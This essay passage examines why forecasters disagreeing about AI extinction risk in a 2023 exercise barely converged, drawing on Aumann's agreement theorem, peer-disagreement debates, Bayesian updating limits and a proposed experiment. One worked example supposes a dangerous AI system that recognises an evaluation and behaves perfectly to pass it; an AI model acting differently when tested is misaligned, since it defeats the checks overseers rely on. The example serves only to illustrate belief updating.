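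Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is what someone would believe before getting any information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have quite different information.

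Common knowledge requires more than knowing each other's estimates. Suppose someone hides a ring in one of four boxes, all equally likely, and Ana and Bea win a prize if the ring is in box 1 or box 4. Ana learns only whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and Bea learns only whether it is in box 4. The ring is in box 1, so Ana puts their chance of winning at a half, and Bea, who has ruled out only box 4, puts it at a third.

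Ana can work out Bea's number, because she knows the ring isn't in box 4. Bea can work out Ana's, because Ana would say a half whichever pair of boxes she had heard about. They know each other's numbers and still differ. But Bea can't be sure that Ana knows hers, because for all Bea knows, the ring is in box 3 and Ana can't rule out box 4.

Now Bea says "a third" aloud. If the ring were in box 3, Ana would rule out box 4 and her estimate would drop to zero. Instead she repeats "a half", so Bea rules out box 3 and moves to a half as well.

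*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are only finitely many things either could have learned. But agreement can take any number of rounds, with both people repeating their conflicting probabilities until the last one. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. For example, two people could both say 25%, both say it again, and then both jump to 75%.

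Someone who had only the record of forecasts from 2023 therefore couldn't prove that anyone was irrational. This is a weak defence of the participants, since it would excuse almost any conversation. The long stalemates are also rare exceptions. The 1982 paper found that two people otherwise agree after one step, and that they reach the same probability as they would by pooling all their information. This happens because an exact probability usually reveals what the person stating it knows.

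A listener learns much less from a round number, and even an exact one can leave unclear how much evidence the speaker has. In Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and says one-third. If each knows that the other made one toss, they both move to a half. But someone who had tossed the coin four times and got three heads would also say two-thirds. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the speaker made may reasonably trust his own estimate more. Likewise, when a concerned participant said 25%, a skeptic had to guess how much evidence that estimate was based on.

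The theorem's assumptions fit the 2023 exercise badly. Participants could know each other's forecasts because they discussed them and their reasons online. But the theorem also requires them to trust each other's reasoning, and some thought the other group had its facts wrong. Not every forecast was an exact statement of belief, either. One skeptic reported arguing endlessly with themselves about how many zeros to put after the decimal point.

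The assumption of a common prior is the most doubtful. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. But he allowed that they may disagree because each suspects the other of systematic errors like those Tversky and Kahneman had described. He wrote that exchanging probabilities can reconcile people who have different information, but not people whose priors differ innately. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups of 2023 started with different priors. If so, they were not obliged to agree however long they talked, though that doesn't make either prior a good one.

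### How much weight an equal deserves

Philosophers ask a related question about how much people should change their minds when they disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. Suppose two sisters, Ana and Bea, each add up the same list of repair estimates and get different totals. Those who favour conciliation think each sister should become much less sure of her total, since one of them has made a mistake and neither has reason to think it was the other. Those who favour standing firm think a sister who added correctly may keep her total, because the estimates support it and her sister's mistake doesn't change them. They argue that if both sisters split the difference, the one who reasoned well would move as far from her total as the one who reasoned badly.

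The first camp can reply that the sister who made the mistake feels just as sure. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, also favor giving weight to other people's opinions. According to Econlib's summary of their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?*, an opinion is a powerful summary of everything its owner knows. Someone who ignores it discards evidence.

The sisters can recheck their sums, but nobody has a record of accurate forecasts for the end of a century. Each side of the AI risk dispute must therefore first decide whether the other's judgment is as good as its own. The superforecasters could point to their short-run accuracy, and the concerned group to its knowledge of the field. Deciding by who has the more sensible view of AI would assume the answer to the question in dispute.

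Even two people who accepted each other as equals would have to decide how to average their forecasts. Averaging 0.1% and 25% as percentages gives 12.6%, while averaging them in log-odds gives 1.8%. Neither group's median moved close to either figure. A few skeptics gave weight to other people's opinions. One doubled their forecast because most of the others were higher, and another raised part of an estimate after hearing that someone else was much more worried than expected. A third mentioned the risk perceived by people who had helped to develop AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton. No concerned participant cited the skeptics' low numbers as a reason for changing their forecast.

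These small updates don't show how much weight participants gave to their opponents' views overall. Participants already knew before April 2023 that intelligent people disagreed about AI. Anyone inclined to defer to those people could have done so by then, and would have had less reason to change their views again during the exercise.

### Why a consistent person can't expect to be persuaded

A consistent forecaster can't expect a discussion to move her in a known direction, because her current probability is the weighted average of those she might hold later. Economists call this the martingale property. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on how people revise beliefs, describes it as difficult to explain to experimental subjects.

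The same rule limits how likely she can think a large change is. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% gives some probability *p* to ending the exercise at 1% or more. Those outcomes contribute at least *p* × 1% to her average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. Therefore *p* × 1% can't exceed 0.1%, and *p* can't exceed 10%. The limit is tighter for larger changes:

| Later forecast | Highest chance someone at 0.1% can give it |
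|---|---|
| 0.2% or more | 50% |
| 1% or more | 10% |
| 5% or more | 2% |
| 25% or more | 0.4% |

A skeptic at 0.1% would contradict their own forecast if they saw more than a 1-in-250 chance of later adopting the median concerned participant's starting forecast. Small expected updates therefore don't prove stubbornness, because even an entirely open-minded person at 0.1% has to expect them.

But the limit applies only to the changes people expect, and actual changes can be larger. If a skeptic's 0.1% is far too low, a good argument should raise it much further than the skeptic expected. Only one skeptic crossed 1% from below during the exercise, going from 0.4% to 1.1%, and that person could consistently have given such a rise a chance of up to 36%. The limit constrained the concerned participants even less. Someone at 25% can consistently give up to a 94% chance to falling to 20% or lower,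 so the arithmetic doesn't explain why five concerned participants ended where they began.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test of whether people change their beliefs by the right amount. A consistent person's beliefs should, on average, move as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty is her probability multiplied by one minus that probability. Someone who swings back and forth without becoming more certain is reacting too strongly to what she hears.

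Between the start and end of the exercise, the concerned group's movement totaled 0.107 and its uncertainty fell by 0.103. The participant who went from 60% to 30% accounts for 84% of that movement, so the close match shows less than it seems to. For forecasts near zero, the test depends on rare large jumps, which 11 skeptics are unlikely to produce. The test also can't detect stubbornness, because someone who ignores all the evidence has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, and so passes perfectly.

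### How the same evidence can push people apart

Suppose Nora and Tom both think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has dangerous aims, and an evaluator is about to test it. Nora expects the test to catch most dangerous systems. Tom thinks a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave perfectly, while a harmless one would make mistakes that look like bad behaviour.

| | Nora | Tom |
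|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous system passes | 25% | 95% |
| Chance that a safe system passes | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of dangerous aims if it passes | 6% | 28% |
| Probability of dangerous aims if it fails | 65% | 3% |

Nora thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous and passes (0.2 × 0.25), and a 72% chance that it is safe and passes (0.8 × 0.9). If it passes, she therefore puts the chance that it is dangerous at 5 in 77, or about 6%. The same calculation with Tom's estimates gives 28%. Both started at 20%, saw the same result and applied Bayes' rule correctly. They moved in opposite directions because they disagreed from the start about what the test measures, much as Vincent and Stella disagreed about what explosive growth would mean.

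Nora and Tom can both foresee that a gap will open between them, but neither can foresee which way their own belief will move, because each one's two possible answers average out at 20%. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that models of this kind therefore miss an important part of real polarization, which is that people often can predict how their own beliefs will drift. Someone who takes a job among people worried about AI may well foresee becoming more worried, while a standard Bayesian couldn't foresee such a change in their own belief.

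Dorst thinks predictable drift can still be rational when evidence is easier to read in one direction than in the other. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, which disputes his conclusion, quotes an example in which Haley has seven seconds to solve a word-completion puzzle that has a solution only if a coin landed heads. If she finds the word, she can be certain of heads. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there was no word or she missed it. Dorst argues that this makes her more confident of heads on average.

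A standard Bayesian could answer that Haley should allow for her own failures. If she usually finds 60% of the words that exist, then finding nothing should lower her credence to 29%, and her average credence across both outcomes stays at 50%. But this requires her to know her failure rate, and people looking for flaws in an argument about AI seldom know theirs. A flaw is also easier to recognise than the absence of one. If participants looked harder for flaws in their opponents' arguments than in their own, both groups could have come away more confident, but nobody recorded where they looked.

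### Four readings of the 2023 result

Perhaps looking for cruxes doesn't change minds. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours, yet no skeptic ended above 2%, and the gap between the two groups' medians, measured in log-odds, fell by only 8%. Some of the structured work even led skeptics to lower their forecasts. One answered a series of questions from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, found that the answers implied a probability about a hundredth of their existing forecast, and cut that forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%. Another went from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations made for a different question.

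The most worried participant went from 65% to 55% and credited the forum discussions and quick forecasts. This drop was nearly a fifth of the total fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Several skeptics also changed their numbers after calls or while preparing for them, though participants did not always move towards their opponents. Whether the exercise failed also depends on what it is compared with. If 22 similar people had argued for two months in the ordinary way and not moved at all, 8% would look like a modest success.

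A more generous reading is that the exercise succeeded at diagnosing what drives the disagreement, which FRI had set out to do from the start. It found that short-run economic growth, which people often argue about, matters little to either side's forecast, and that both groups expect powerful AI this century. Someone can learn which questions are more useful to argue about without changing their forecast.

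But the diagnosis is incomplete. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find cruxes that would close more of the gap, but the best one for the years before 2030 accounts for only about a twentieth of it. They connect much of the rest to differences in worldview, but say they don't know why the groups' worldviews differ. They suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives, which the exercise wasn't designed to tell apart. The cruxes are also unconfirmed until someone checks whether people change their forecasts in response to the answers the way they said they would.

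Small updates may have been warranted because, as the researchers point out, participants got little new evidence about AI's future from talking and reading comments. The two groups helped to devise the questions, but the exercise ended more than six years before most of the answers were due. Kahneman and Hertwig, by contrast, tested their agreed wording of the Linda problem on students. The reasons participants gave for updating fit this explanation fairly well, since half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response to AI outside the project.

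However, people can change their minds without new facts, because nobody sees everything that follows from what they already know. One skeptic raised their forecast partly because they realised that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed only in 2120 or 2220. A lack of new evidence also can't explain why the groups started so far apart. People with a common prior and the same evidence should have agreed from the start, and if their evidence differed, they had eight weeks to share it. A lack of new evidence can therefore explain the small updates only in combination with different priors or a lack of trust.

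Motives and group loyalty could explain that lack of trust. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that factors unrelated to the truth shaped people's beliefs, and Aumann reports a similar suggestion from Tversky, that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. An AI safety researcher who came to think the danger negligible might need a new career, and a superforecaster who forecast doom might worry about looking gullible. The format may also have encouraged loyalty, since it sorted people into two camps, and one skeptic wrote of the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". Each group also expected to learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds.

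The concerned participants' final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, although loyalty to a group should keep its members close together. Loyalty should also make concessions rare, but six of the 11 moved towards the skeptics and none moved away. Motives might still have made those concessions smaller, but nobody measured motives. A link between people's jobs and their beliefs wouldn't show which came first, because people who think AI is dangerous have a good reason to work on AI safety.

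The participants' stated reasons best fit the explanation that they updated little because they saw little new evidence and started from different priors. Those reasons may be incomplete, though, because people are unlikely to list loyalty or embarrassment among them. This explanation is also compatible with the method having usefully diagnosed the disagreement. The claim that the method failed is the hardest to assess, because it depends on a comparison FRI didn't make.

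### What the design can't settle

FRI had no comparison group of skeptics and concerned participants who talked for eight weeks without looking for cruxes, and none who only read the news and forecast alone. The results therefore can't separate the effect of looking for cruxes from the effects of ordinary conversation or of thinking about one subject for 80 hours.

FRI also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which makes some drift towards the middle likely even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a woman's forecast varies between 15% and 35% depending on the day. Researchers looking for worried people are more likely to choose her on a day when she says 35%, and the next time they ask, she will probably say less. For people chosen because their forecasts were very low, the drift would be upwards. Both medians moved in the direction this drift would produce.

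Some of the movement toward the middle had probably happened before the exercise began. FRI picked skeptics who had put extinction below 1% in 2022, but two of them started the 2023 exercise at 3% and 1.5%, perhaps partly because it asked about existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. FRI picked concerned participants whom it expected to be above 10%, but three of them started at 10% or lower. FRI could have measured how much forecasts changed without discussion by asking each person for two, a few weeks apart, before any discussion took place.

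The effect of news during those two months is harder to account for. All 22 participants could follow it while they argued, and its effect can't be separated from that of the discussions using the reasons they gave. Some headlines might have meant less to a concerned participant who hadn't heard the skeptics' arguments.

### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes an experiment on other topics that had some of the missing features. Researchers recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared a debate with advice from a single AI, which argued for the right answer half the time. They measured changes in belief and confidence, and they could also measure accuracy because they asked about factual claims.

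A study of crux-finding could recruit people from both sides of a dispute, take two forecasts from each of them a month apart, and then assign them at random to one of five groups:

- people who follow the news and forecast alone;
- people who talk to an opponent, with no mention of cruxes;
- people who look for cruxes with an opponent;
- people who do the same and then learn the answer to a crux they named;
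- people who do the same and then learn the answer to a question that outside experts consider important.

The answers could come from finished but unpublished research, such as an evaluator's test results. All five groups would spend the same number of hours on the subject. In each group, half the participants would know that their own side would see their final forecasts, and the other half would forecast in private.

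The groups that forecast alone would show the combined effect of news, drift and time spent thinking. After subtracting that, the four readings predict different results:

| Reading | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The method fails | Looking for cruxes moves people no more than ordinary talk, and the answers don't change forecasts as people predicted |
| It succeeds at diagnosis | The answer to a crux people named moves them more than the answer the experts chose, and about as far as they predicted |
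| Participants lacked new evidence | Both kinds of talk move people little, and either answer moves them much further |
| Motives and loyalty block movement | People move further when they forecast in private |

More than one of these could be true. The study would also have to be much larger than FRI's. Judging by how much the concerned participants' changes varied in 2023, each group would need roughly 120 concerned people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference half the size of their average change in log-odds. That is about 600 concerned people in total, and at least as many skeptics. There may not be enough willing specialists in AI safety, so researchers would probably have to start with members of the public or with other disputes. They should include some questions that will have answers within a year, so that they can test whether crux-finding brings opponents closer to the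 truth as well as to each other.
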